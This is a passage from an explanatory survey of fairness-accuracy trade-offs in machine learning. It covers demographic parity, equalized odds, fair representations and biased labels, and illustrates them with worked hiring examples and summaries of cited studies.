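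Suppose the groups are equal in size and the best predictions average $50,000 for men and $40,000 for women, with the same spread. To close the gap, each man's prediction moves down by $5,000 and each woman's moves up by $5,000. With dollars counted in thousands, the excess squared error is 5², or 25. In the noiseless case this equals ρ² times the variance of Y, so Zhao and colleagues' bound is exact here.

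The cost is higher if the spreads differ. Suppose both sets of predictions follow bell curves, with standard deviations of $20,000 for men and $12,000 for women. Matching the spreads adds another 16 to the cost, for a total of 41. If the averages were equal and only the spreads differed, the correlation between sex and income would be zero, and so would the bound, but the cost of parity would still be 16.

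For any number of groups, the formula is

excess squared error = minimum over ν of Σ w_a · W₂²(μ_a, ν)

The sum runs over the groups. The weight w_a is the share of people in group a, μ_a is the distribution of the best predictions in that group, and ν is the common distribution that all groups will share. W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, and its square is the smallest average squared distance that predictions must move to turn one distribution into the other. The best ν is called the barycenter, and it minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to the groups' distributions.

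Under squared error, any change to the best predictions increases the expected error, so parity preserves accuracy only if those predictions already have the same distribution in every group. The accuracy of a yes-or-no decision is less sensitive to such changes, as the example of strong and weak records showed.

### Yes-or-no decisions with noisy labels

Xian and colleagues solve the corresponding problem for classification. Each person's score is the true probability that their label is positive given X and A. Accepting someone with a score of 0.6 is a mistake with probability 0.4, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability 0.6. So the most accurate unconstrained classifier accepts everyone with a score above 0.5.

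Under demographic parity, the classifier must accept the same share of each group. For any given share, it minimizes error by accepting the people with the highest scores in each group and breaking ties at random. The best classifier under this constraint uses the share that gives the lowest overall error.

Parity reduces accuracy when it reverses decisions, and the number of errors each reversal adds depends on the score. Rejecting a person with a score of 0.6 instead of accepting them adds 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, errors on average. A reversal adds 0.8 errors at a score of 0.9, one error at a score of 1, and none at a score of 0.5.

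Suppose the employer has these (invented) applicants:

| Chance of being qualified | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 |
| 60% | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 20 |
| 10% | 30 | 50 |

As in the earlier examples, 60 men and 40 women are qualified on average. The unconstrained classifier shortlists 70 men and 30 women and makes 32 errors on average. The best fair classifier shortlists 50 of each. To do so, it rejects the 20 men with a 60% chance of being qualified and accepts the 20 women with a 40% chance. Each of these 40 changes adds 0.2 errors on average, so the total rises by 8, to 40. Shortlisting 51 of each would save 0.2 errors by accepting one of those men, but add 0.8 by accepting a woman with a 10% chance. Shortlisting 49 of each would save 0.2 errors by rejecting one of those women, but add 0.8 by rejecting a man with a 90% chance.

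The base-rate gap alone does not determine how many errors parity adds. The gap is 0.20 for this employer, for the all-knowing recruiter, and for the employer whose records sorted applicants into strong and weak. Among 200 people, parity added 8 errors for this employer. It added 20 for the recruiter, because it reversed 20 decisions she was certain about, and none for the employer with strong and weak records, because it reversed no decisions.

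When scores vary continuously, the best shared rate is the one at which the two groups' cut-off scores, weighted by group size, average 0.5. For example, if the groups are equal in size and the cut-off for men is 0.6, the cut-off for women is 0.4.

An experiment by McNamara and colleagues also suggests that the gap Δ is a poor guide to the cost. They trained a network to hide sex in census records, where Δ was 0.197, and race in records of criminal offences in Florida, where it was 0.148. As they put more weight on hiding the group, the risk of error in predicting the label rose only slightly in both datasets, and less on the census records despite their larger gap. They attribute this to features that are unrelated to the group but can still predict the label. The comparison is rough because the network may not have hidden the group equally well in both datasets.

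### The general formula

The method extends to any number of groups and classes. Each person now has a list of probabilities, one for each class, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let r_a be the distribution of these lists in group a, and let q be the shares of people whom the classifier assigns to each class, which parity requires to be the same in every group. The lowest possible error is

minimum error = minimum over q of Σ w_a · ½ W₁(r_a, q)

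This is again a barycenter problem, but it differs from the squared-error problem in two ways. The classifier must move each person's list of class probabilities all the way to a definite class, such as 1, 0 and 0, and distance is the sum of the absolute changes, not the squared changes. For example, moving 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the first class changes the entries by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total distance of 1. Half of this is 0.5, which is the probability that the first class is wrong. Averaged over everyone, half the distance is therefore the classifier's error rate.

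Subtracting the lowest error of an unconstrained classifier, for which each group may have its own q, gives the excess error. Under approximate parity, the groups' shares may differ by a set amount, and the rest of the formula stays the same. With two groups, two classes and no noise, the formula reduces to the earlier lower bound on overall error, which is Δ times the smaller group's share.

The formula holds for classifiers that use A as an input and may make some decisions at random. It also gives the lowest error possible with a fair representation, because any classifier built on a fair representation satisfies parity, and the best fair classifier's decisions can themselves be used as a fair representation. The lowest error may be higher if the model is not given the group and cannot fully infer it from X.

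In practice, a model must estimate the true scores. Xian and colleagues prove that their method achieves parity even with inaccurate scores, provided the distribution of those scores in each group is known. For a yes-or-no label, its error exceeds the minimum by at most twice the average inaccuracy of the scores. If the scores are off by 0.05 on average, the excess could be as large as 0.10, which is more than the 0.04 that parity added to the error in the example with 200 applicants.

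### A gap without a cost, and a cost without a gap

Two examples adapted from Xian and colleagues show that the excess error from requiring parity can differ from the base-rate gap. In the first, the two groups are equal in size, and everyone in one group has a 10% chance of a positive label while everyone in the other has a 30% chance, so the base-rate gap is 0.20. The most accurate classifier predicts "no" for everyone, because every score is below 0.5. It already satisfies parity, so the excess error is zero. Its total error is 0.20, the expected share of people with a positive label.

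In the version by Xian and colleagues, everyone in one group is certain to be positive, and everyone in the other has a 50% chance. They say parity doesn't reduce accuracy here because several classifiers tie for the highest accuracy, and one of them is fair. But a tie isn't necessary, because in the case with chances of 10% and 30%, a single classifier is the most accurate and it also satisfies parity.

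However, removing group information in this case preserves accuracy only for yes-or-no decisions. A model that must report a probability without using the group can do no better than to report 20% for everyone, which adds 0.01 to the squared error and 0.047 bits to the cross-entropy. A bank that only approves or rejects loans might therefore lose no accuracy, while one that sets interest rates by the risk of default would lose some.

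The case also limits where the result in bits applies. Zhao and colleagues add in a footnote that Δ·H(A) is still an additional cost for any learning algorithm when labels are noisy. Here Δ·H(A) is 0.20 bits, but the additional cost is only 0.047 bits. Like the bound on joint error, the formula holds only for the total cost, which here is the best fair predictor's cross-entropy of 0.72 bits.

The opposite case is the earlier example with equal base rates of 40%, in which the records identify the qualified men exactly and every woman has a score of 0.4. Parity added eight errors among 200 applicants, and the formula shows why any shared acceptance rate adds errors. If the classifier accepts a share q of each group, its error rate for men is the distance between q and 0.4. Its error rate for women is 0.4 + 0.2q, because accepting a woman is wrong 60% of the time and rejecting her is wrong 40%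 of the time.

With equal groups, the average error is 0.40 when q is zero. It falls to 0.24 at q = 0.4 and then rises again, so it stays above the unconstrained classifier's 0.20 even though Δ is zero.

The best shared rate also depends on the sizes of the groups. If men were less than a sixth of the applicants, accepting nobody would give the lowest error under parity, because accepting both groups at the same rate would add more mistakes among women than it prevented among men.

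Better data would remove the extra errors caused by parity in this case. If the women's records also identified who was qualified, the employer could accept the 40 qualified people of each sex and make no errors. When base rates differ, better data can increase the extra errors. If the strong and weak records improved until they showed exactly who was qualified, a fair classifier's errors would fall from 40 to 20, but the number caused by parity would rise from 0 to 20.

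## The view that the cost comes from removing too much

Some researchers conclude that demographic parity requires removing too much information. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified, a recruiter who knows exactly who is qualified makes no errors until she has to shortlist men and women at the same rate. Her list of qualified applicants carries some information about sex, but only because qualification does. On this view, the representation Z may keep that information and should lose only what it reveals about the group A beyond the label Y. Formally, Z should be independent of A given Y, so that every classifier built on Z satisfies equalized odds.

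The perfect predictor, Z = Y, meets this condition for any base-rate gap Δ. All qualified people have the same Z, so Z cannot be used to tell qualified men from qualified women.

Zhao and Gordon's theorem still holds here, but it no longer forces any errors. Their lower bound on the joint error is Δ minus the parity gap, and equalized odds allows a parity gap. Suppose a classifier accepts a share t of the qualified people and a share f of the unqualified people in both groups. A group with base rate p then has a positive rate of pt + (1 − p)f, so

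parity gap = Δ × |t − f|

The employer's first shortlist had t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, which gives the gap of 0.14 found earlier by counting. When t is larger than f, the lower bound becomes Δ × (1 − t + f), which is zero for a perfect classifier. For any other classifier, the bound is never larger than the joint error that t and f already imply.

### One adversary for each label

The adversary of Edwards and Storkey guesses A from Z among all people at once, so training against it hides even the group information that comes with the label. Madras and colleagues gave their adversary the true label as an extra input. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, instead trained two adversaries. One adversary sees only people with negative labels and guesses their group from Z. The other does the same for people with positive labels. The feature extractor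 and classifier then learn to predict Y well while making both adversaries fail:

total loss = balanced error in predicting Y − ρ × (balanced error of adversary 1 + balanced error of adversary 2)

The weight ρ again sets the importance of removal. Balanced error is the sum of the error rates in two classes, whatever their sizes. For the label, it is the false negative rate plus the false positive rate. For an adversary, it is the error rate on men plus the error rate on women. An adversary that ignores Z and always guesses "man" is right about every man and wrong about every woman, so its balanced error is 1, and it gains nothing from men being the majority. If no adversary can achieve a balanced error below 1 in either label class, Z is independent of A given Y.

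Error counts have no usable gradient, so in practice the method minimises cross-entropy, with each class weighted by the inverse of its share of the data. In the census records 24.6% of people have high incomes, so a mistake about a high earner counts about three times as much as one about a low earner. Each person's label and group are needed only during training, because the finished model takes only X as input.

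Zhao and colleagues prove that under equalized odds the joint error is at most twice the balanced error, so a small balanced error guarantees a small joint error. It also helps with accuracy parity, because under equalized odds

difference between the groups' error rates = Δ × |false positive rate − false negative rate|

For the employer's first shortlist, the difference between the groups' error rates is 0.20 × |0.2 − 0.1|, or 0.02, which matches the 14 errors on men and 16 on women. A model that predicts a low income for everyone in the census records also satisfies equalized odds, and its overall error is only 0.246. But it is wrong about 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women. Its balanced error is 1, no better than guessing, so training on balanced error discourages this solution. When equalized odds holds only approximately, the difference between the groups' error rates is at most Δ times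 the balanced error, plus twice the equalized-odds gap. That gap is the larger of the differences between the two groups in t and in f.

### The first experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the census records, with sex as A, and on the COMPAS dataset of 6,172 records of criminal defendants in Florida, with race as A. In COMPAS, 40.0% of white and 52.9% of black defendants reoffended within two years. They compared their method with a network without an adversary, the methods of Edwards and Storkey and of Madras and colleagues, and a variant of their own method that used balanced error only for the adversaries.

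On the census records, the full method reduced the difference between men's and women's error rates almost to zero at the largest weight, 1,000. Under every other method, the difference was about 0.12. All three methods that targeted equalized odds achieved a small gap on that criterion. They also reduced the parity gap, though less than the method of Edwards and Storkey, which targets parity directly.

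The full method closed the difference in error rates between the groups, but its joint error on the census records was much higher, so the group with the lower error rate must have lost accuracy. This drop in accuracy comes largely from the balanced target loss, which makes the model misclassify more low earners as high earners in order to miss fewer of the rare high earners. On the COMPAS records, where the two labels are almost equally common, every method lost accuracy as the weight grew, and the full method lost the least.

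The variant also came closer to equalized odds on the census records than Madras and colleagues' method did. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the second adversary and a better loss function for the adversaries. They changed both at once, so it's unclear from the comparison how much the second adversary contributed.

### What conditional removal leaves in place

Equalized odds lets the groups' positive rates differ, and the difference grows as the classifier improves, up to Δ. The criterion therefore does not help an employer who wants to shortlist the groups at equal rates. It also assumes the labels are correct. If a biased recruiter decided who counts as qualified, Z = Y reproduces that bias and still satisfies equalized odds.

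The group can still be partly inferred from Z. A representation that is independent of A given Y contains at most I(A;Y) bits of information about the group, which is only 0.037 bits on the census records. But this is an average, and Z can reveal more about some people. If Z is the label itself, learning that a person has a high income raises the probability that the person is a man from 67% to 85%.

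Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*, require equalized odds and also limit such inferences by capping how far any single value of Z may shift the probabilities of the groups. The model sees only X, which is related to the group only through the label. When the cap ε is small and there are two groups, the most information that Z can keep about the label is roughly proportional to ε², so halving the cap leaves about a quarter of the information.

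In the worked example, the smaller group makes up 31% of people, and X carries about 0.014 bits of information about the label. If knowing Z may not move the probability that a person belongs to the smaller group more than about 0.9 percentage points from 31%, the formula implies that Z can keep about 0.003 of those 0.014 bits. X already satisfies equalized odds in this example, so the whole loss comes from the limit on inferring group membership from Z.

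Conditional removal also ensures equalized odds only for the task whose labels were used in training. Suppose the employer reuses Z = Y to predict which employees will stay for a year, and half of each sex stay, regardless of qualification. A classifier that outputs Z predicts "stay" for 60% of the men who stay and 40% of the women who stay, so it violates equalized odds for the new label. Z still provides a weaker guarantee. It differs between the groups only through the original label, so no classifier built on it can have a parity gap above that label's Δ, here 0.20. A representation independent of A would guarantee a parity gap of zero for every task.

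### The cost when labels are noisy

When labels are noisy, no perfect predictor exists, and equalized odds can reduce accuracy more than demographic parity does. In the earlier example with 40 qualified people of each sex, the records showed exactly which men were qualified but gave no information about which women were. Demographic parity raised errors from 40 to 48.

Under equalized odds, the best rule is to reject everyone, which makes 80 errors. The employer has no information about the women, so it can only accept qualified and unqualified women at the same rate. Equalized odds then requires it to accept qualified and unqualified men at that rate too, so it must ignore records that identify the qualified men perfectly.

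In the example of strong and weak records, parity did not reduce accuracy, because the most accurate rule already shortlisted 50 people of each sex. But that rule accepted 75% of the qualified men and 87.5% of the qualified women, along with 12.5% of the unqualified men and 25% of the unqualified women. Equalized odds requires these rates to be the same for both sexes. To achieve this with the fewest expected errors, the employer must reject a random ninth of the women with strong records and accept a random ninth of the men with weak ones. Both groups then have rates of 78% and 22%, and the expected number of errors rises from 40 to 44.4. The change also moves places from women to men on a shortlist that had equal numbers of each.

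*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) identifies when there is no such cost. It covers equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that concerns only people with positive labels. In one of its results, X is a single number that follows a bell curve for each combination of label and group. The best classifier that knows the group then satisfies equal opportunity under every weighting of the two kinds of error only if the labels are equally easy to separate in both groups and the base rates are equal. The base-rate gap therefore matters for this criterion as well. If men are more often qualified, the best classifier accepts men with slightly weaker records than it requires of women, and so accepts a larger share of qualified men than of qualified women.

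### Measuring the remaining cost

Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, proved a ceiling on the accuracy of any classifier that predicts from X. For each group, they take the total variation distance between the records of people with positive and negative labels. It is 0 if X reveals nothing about the label in that group and 1 if it reveals the label completely. Let D be the smaller of the two groups' distances. Under exact equalized odds,

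accuracy ≤ share of the commoner label + share of the rarer label × D

The group whose labels are harder to predict therefore sets the limit for both, as in the example with 80 errors. Zhong and Tandon estimated the ceilings for three datasets:

| Dataset | No constraint | Equalized-odds gap of at most 0.05 | Exact equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 80.1% | 72.3% | 69.5% |
| Law School | 81.4% | 74.3% | 72.4% |
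| Adult (census) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 89.0% |

The columns give ceilings that even the best classifier may not reach, so the differences between them don't measure how much accuracy is lost. The estimated distances are also uncertain. For COMPAS they are 0.31 and 0.34 within the two groups but 0.55 in the pooled data. Pooling can raise the distance only because X also reveals the group, and this could add only about 0.12, given the base-rate gap of 0.129 that Zhao and colleagues report. At least one of the estimates must be wrong, so the drop of almost 11 points for COMPAS is unreliable.

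Later work aims at the frontier itself. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate it for equal opportunity from two facts about each person: the group, and the probability that the label is positive. The constraint changes the best classifier's cut-off probability from 0.5 to

1 / (2 − λ/m) for one group and 1 / (2 + λ/w) for the other

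Here m and w are the shares of all applicants who are qualified men and qualified women. For the employer, these are 0.3 and 0.2. At λ = 0.06, the cut-off is 0.56 for men and 0.43 for women. A search over λ finds the pair of cut-offs that reduces the gap to the permitted level, and the error rate at those cut-offs follows from the probabilities. On the census records, the estimated frontier had lower error than every trained method in the comparison, even though the probabilities came from a simple model. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this kind of solution to full equalized odds and to many groups, with one adjustment per group for each of the two rates.

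Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, measures both utility and the fairness violation in bits. Utility is the information that the prediction carries about Y. The violation is the information it carries about A among people with the same label, which is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. Xu's main theorem concerns predictors that may choose at random between several models and record which one they used. For these, the frontier is concave, so each further reduction of the same size in the violation lowers utility by at least as much as the one before. This is because a random choice between two models achieves the average of their utilities and violations, so the frontier can't fall below the straight line between them.

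A second theorem shows when a loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose X is independent of A given Y, and every label occurs in every group. Then a predictor that satisfies equalized odds can do no better than the best predictor that ignores A. For example, suppose 90% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones pass a test, regardless of sex, and that among an employer's applicants who pass, 87% of the men and 75% of the women are qualified. Separate forecasts of 87% for men and 75% for women are more informative than the overall figure of 82%, but they violate equalized odds because qualified men and qualified women receive different forecasts.

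Xu also trained several methods on real data and recorded the best accuracy at each permitted gap, defined as the average of the groups' differences in false positive and false negative rates. On CelebA, a collection of about 203,000 photographs of faces, the best yes-or-no classifier was 84.3% accurate with a gap of at most 0.05, 66.4% at 0.02 and 64.3% at 0.01. Some of this drop comes from training, although it resembles the steep loss of accuracy that the theorem allows. Using the 84.3% classifier for a random third of the images and the 64.3% classifier for the rest would give about 71% accuracy with a gap of about 0.02, compared with 66.4% for the best single trained model.

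On the census records, the best accuracy fell from 79.2% at a gap of 0.05 to 74.6% at 0.01. Predicting a low income for everyone is about 75% accurate and has no gap, so the 74.6% result is due to a failure of training rather than to the requirement of equalized odds.

Better prediction can eliminate the loss of accuracy. If the strong and weak records improved until they showed exactly who was qualified, the errors added by equalized odds would fall from 4.4 to zero, while those added by parity would rise. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) prove a related result in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* for models whose forecasts are correct on average, so that 30% of the people given a 30% chance turn out positive. Such forecasts can still be too high for one group and too low for another, or produce larger errors for one group among people with the same label. A weighted sum of these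 two kinds of unfairness equals the model's squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the positive people and its share of the negative people.

For the employer, men make up 60% of the qualified applicants and 40% of the unqualified ones, so a squared error of 0.15 gives a total unfairness of 0.03. Reducing one kind of unfairness without improving accuracy only increases the other. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments, many fairness methods mostly traded one kind for the other, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase total unfairness.

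## The view that accuracy is measured against biased labels

Every loss of accuracy described so far is a count of predictions that differ from the label Y in the data, but people may have produced those labels unfairly. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) describes an American health-care algorithm that used patients' medical costs as a measure of their medical needs. Less money had gone to black patients than to white patients with the same needs, so black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score. A model that corrected this would predict medical needs more accurately, even though its predictions of costs would be worse.

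On this view, a fair model that loses accuracy may only be agreeing less often with biased labels. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, point out that researchers cite biased labels as a reason to build fair models, then test the models against those same labels.

Suppose that 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are truly qualified, but a biased recruiter supplies the labels and records 20 of the qualified women as unqualified. The recorded base rates are 40% and 20%, so Δ is 0.20 in the data, although the true gap is zero. Two models might then perform like this:

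| Model | Shortlist | Errors against the labels | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the recruiter's labels | 40 men, 20 women | 0 | 20 |
| Shortlists everyone who is qualified | 40 men, 40 women | 20 | 0 |

The second model makes no mistakes and satisfies demographic parity. Its joint error against the recruiter's labels is 0.20, which equals the lower bound that Zhao and Gordon proved. The theorem holds for these labels, but all 20 disagreements between the model and the labels are the recruiter's mistakes.

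However, the employer has only the recruiter's labels to train on. The example shows that a fair model can be better than it looks, but it doesn't show that enforcing parity on biased labels would produce such a model.

### Simulated label bias

Wick and colleagues tested this with simulations because they had no real dataset with the true labels. They generated records in which the true label was independent of the group, then changed some labels to the protected group's disadvantage. They trained an ordinary classifier and three fair ones on the biased labels, and scored them with F1, a measure that falls as false positives or false negatives increase. They also used the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, where they treated recorded reoffending as the truth, dropped records until the groups had equal base rates, and added bias.

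The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate when tested against the biased labels, as in most earlier studies. They were more accurate when tested against the true labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias.

Wick and colleagues made the true labels fair and then found that fairness helps, which can look circular. They raise this objection themselves and reply that a classifier that guesses at random is also fair. Parity fixes only how many people a model accepts from each group, so selecting the right people must depend on something else.

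Suppose the recruiter rejects 24 of the 40 qualified women at random. A woman whose record shows that she is qualified then has a 40% chance of a positive label, and an unqualified woman has none. The classifier that best fits these labels rejects every woman, because each woman's chance of a positive label is below 50%. Its predictions differ from only 16 of the labels, but it wrongly rejects all 40 qualified women.

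Under parity, the classifier that best fits the labels accepts 40 people of each sex. The 40 women it accepts are the qualified ones, because they still have higher scores than the unqualified women. It disagrees with 24 labels but makes no true errors. Parity therefore adds 8 errors when measured against the labels, but removes 40 true errors.

This works because the recruiter's bias was random among qualified women. Suppose instead that the recruiter rejects the 20 qualified women who have taken a career break, and the records mention the break. A model then has no basis in the labels for ranking these 20 above the 60 unqualified women. If it has to shortlist 40 women to match the 40 men, it takes the 20 the recruiter accepted and picks the other 20 at random from the remaining 80. On average, only 5 of those are qualified, so the model makes 30 true errors, compared with 20 for a model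 that copies the labels.

Favier and colleagues likewise argue that, for the health-care algorithm, balancing the labels between the groups is not enough unless the right patients' labels change. Their theorems on label bias assume that the bias depends only on a person's group and true label, and they acknowledge that real bias may be more complex.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels were changed to negative. Changing only a fifth of them had a sizable effect on fairness, and label bias had a larger effect than having few members of the group in the data.

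### When people are missing from the data

Correctly labelled data can also mislead if the people in them are unrepresentative. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a university, which sees the grades of the students it admits but never learns how the applicants it rejects would have done. Favier and colleagues suspect a similar selection bias in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Its model relied on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people for the same behaviour.

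Wick and colleagues simulated selection bias by making people with positive labels rarer in the protected group's training data. They left the test data representative and kept the label bias at 20%. Two of the three fair methods enforced parity on the training data. Both overcorrected, favoring the protected group, and lost accuracy even when it was measured against the biased labels.

Favier and colleagues later proved why the two kinds of bias differ. Label bias changes the labels but leaves the people in the data representative, so a perfect model satisfies parity on the biased data if the true base rates are equal, and parity is then the right target. Selection bias changes who is in the data, so a perfect model can violate parity on the biased data.

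For example, suppose again that 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified and all the labels are correct, but 20 of the qualified women are missing from the data. The data then contain 20 qualified and 60 unqualified women. A perfect model shortlists 40% of the men and 25% of the women in the data. If the employer insists on shortlisting 40% of each group, the model must also accept 12 unqualified women. Applied to all 100 women, the same rule accepts 52, compared with 40 of the 100 men.

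The third fair method of Wick and colleagues avoided this by enforcing parity on a separate set of unlabeled records that represented everyone. It stayed close to parity regardless of the amount of selection bias, and was more accurate than the ordinary classifier. Reviewers for the NeurIPS 2019 conference accepted the paper for its ideas, although they found the experiments weak. One reviewer objected that the method assumes the unlabeled data is fair, and that it isn't obvious where to get such data.

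An adversary that removes group information has the same weakness, since it is usually trained only on data about the people in the training set. Favier and colleagues compared five methods in simulations. An adversarial method was the best at correcting label bias but did not handle selection bias well. The prototype method of Zemel and colleagues performed poorly under both.

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, moved these tests to real datasets that showed little discrimination to begin with. Each dataset had a numerical score, such as an exam grade, and the label recorded whether the score reached a pass mark. To add bias, they either lowered the disadvantaged group's scores before applying the pass mark or removed people from the data in one of three ways. When they tested models on data without the added bias, they found no trade-off between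 fairness and accuracy. They state that this result assumes a fair model should come closer to the fairer labels. The best correction depended on the kind of bias.

### Pupils with two sets of labels

In all these experiments, the researchers invented the bias. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, collected biased judgements from people instead. They used an existing dataset that describes school pupils' free time and study habits and records whether they passed an exam. They showed participants some of the facts about each pupil and asked them to predict the grade. The participants underrated boys, as Lenders and Calders had expected from common stereotypes of boys as lazy and immature.

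Each pupil therefore has two labels, a biased guess and an actual exam result. Lenders and Calders treat the exam result as fair because every pupil had the chance to show what they could do, which a rejected job applicant never gets.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) benchmarks ten fairness methods on these data, which cover 856 pupils. The methods include the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues and the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the human guesses, varied how strongly each method enforced fairness, and averaged the results over five random training and test splits.

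Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the guesses, but the same models were more accurate when tested against the exam results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the exam results, so a benchmark with only biased labels could lead researchers to choose the wrong method.

This is stronger evidence than the simulations, because real people produced the bias. But it comes from one small dataset, where one percentage point of accuracy represents fewer than nine pupils. Lenders and Calders also set out to collect biased guesses, so the result doesn't show how biased the labels in other datasets are. Defrance and colleagues add that the exam results probably contain some bias too, and that datasets with two sets of labels are rare and often small.

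In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) studied the same pupils, but they modelled how the guesses might have gone wrong instead of enforcing parity. For example, they specified the probability that a guesser fails a boy who in fact passed. A neural network learned to predict the exam result, and their program converted its prediction into a likely guess, which they compared with the recorded guess. Their model predicted the exam results better than the fairness methods they compared it with, although those methods wrongly appeared better when measured against the guesses.

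They found a second dataset with two sets of labels, the CelebA photographs of faces. Other researchers had corrected the label for whether a person's mouth is slightly open, which the original annotators had marked inconsistently. Training on the corrected labels instead of the original ones improved the F1 score on the corrected labels by about 10%. Adriaensen and colleagues' method recovered part of this improvement using the original labels. However, the groups in this test were defined by smiling, blurriness or high cheekbones, so it provides little evidence about discrimination.

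### Ideal distributions

Another argument for measuring accuracy on other data is that the features are distorted, even if the labels are correct. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020) assume that X records people's true abilities with some distortion, which is worse for a group that has had fewer opportunities. This makes it harder to tell qualified members of that group from unqualified ones. The fairness criterion is equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that concerns qualified people.

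They measure how well the data separate the two labels by Chernoff information. If P₀ is the distribution of X among a group's unqualified members and P₁ the distribution among its qualified ones, it is

C(P₀, P₁) = −min over u of log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u

where the sum runs over all values of X and u lies between 0 and 1. C is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they overlap less. When the two labels are equally common, the best classifier's error rate is at most e^(−C).

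In the paper's example, X is an exam score that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4. C is 2 for the advantaged group and 1.125 for the disadvantaged group.

If half of each group is qualified, the best cut-off lies midway between the two averages, at 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged one. These cut-offs reject 2.3% of qualified people in the first group and 6.7% in the second, so they violate equal opportunity. Lowering the second cut-off to 2 makes the rates equal. But the lower cut-off also accepts 15.9% of the disadvantaged group's unqualified members and raises the group's error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%.

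Dutta and colleagues prove that this happens whenever C differs between the groups. The best classifier for each group then violates equal opportunity, and any correction lowers accuracy in at least one group. (They measure both fairness and accuracy by exponents like C, which approximate the error rates.)

Their main theorem shows that the disadvantaged group always has a pair of what they call ideal distributions, one for each label, on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate one. It is then as accurate as the best classifier for the advantaged group. In the example, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group would average 0 instead of 1 under such a pair. The best cut-off would then be 2 for both groups, with an error rate of 2.3% in each. Dutta and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure accuracy on such ideal data.

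But the existence of an ideal distribution doesn't show that it is the real one. Suppose that, without the distortion, the disadvantaged group's qualified members would have averaged 5, and its unqualified members 1. The two groups would again be equally easy to classify, and the best cut-offs would satisfy equal opportunity. But the best cut-off for the disadvantaged group would be 3, which is stricter than the original 2.5. The theorem leaves out this possibility because it covers only distributions that suit the cut-off of 2, and we can't tell from the exam scores which distribution is the true one. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that ideal distributions are not unique, and suggest choosing the pair closest to the observed data, which is a reasonable convention but not evidence about people's abilities.

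The assumption that the labels are correct also limits which errors the theorem can be used to excuse. The 15.9% of unqualified people whom the fair cut-off accepts really are unqualified, so accepting them is an error. These errors would disappear only for a hypothetical group with different scores.

Dutta and colleagues also prove a more practical result, that collecting an additional feature increases a group's C if and only if the feature contains information about the label that X does not. In the example, a score calculated from the first exam would leave C unchanged. They instead add a second exam for the disadvantaged group, on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2, and C rises from 1.125 to 1.25. The group's lowest error rate falls from 6.7% to 5.7%, and its error rate under equal opportunity falls from 9.1% to 7.3%. Equal opportunity therefore adds 1.6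 percentage points of error instead of 2.4.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites other work in which researchers improved fairness and accuracy together, either by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in the data they had. An additional test helps with equal opportunity only if it better distinguishes between the labels within the disadvantaged group. Under demographic parity, better data can increase the loss of accuracy, as with the strong and weak records.

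### When the true base rates differ

Most of the experiments above that found no trade-off started from true labels that were equally or nearly equally common in both groups. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) cites a result by Menon and Williamson that maximum accuracy and maximum fairness are compatible only if the label is independent of the group. Wick and colleagues reply that independence is a reasonable assumption in many situations, such as when the label reflects ability, but they accept that enforcing parity can reduce accuracy where the assumption is false.

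Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified, but the recruiter records half of the qualified women as unqualified. The recorded gap in qualification rates is 0.40, and the true gap is 0.20. Any classifier that satisfies parity therefore has a joint error of at least 0.40 measured against the labels and at least 0.20 measured against true qualifications. The biased labels double the minimum error, but half of it would remain if the labels were correct.

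Parity improves true accuracy here only if the bias is strong enough. Suppose the recruiter chooses at random which qualified women to reject, and the records show who is qualified. If the recruiter rejects fewer than half of the qualified women, an ordinary classifier still accepts all of them and makes no true errors, while parity adds 20. If the recruiter rejects more than half, the ordinary classifier rejects every woman and makes 40 true errors, which parity reduces to 20.

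Wick and colleagues saw the same pattern when they kept the original, unequal base rates in the COMPAS records. When the labels had little bias, the fair methods were less accurate than the ordinary one, even when measured against the labels the researchers treated as true. With enough bias, the fair methods were more accurate than the ordinary one.

Biased labels can also hide a loss of accuracy. If the recruiter instead overlooks 20 of the 60 qualified men, the recorded base rates are equal, and parity appears to require no errors, although it forces 20 errors when measured against true qualifications.

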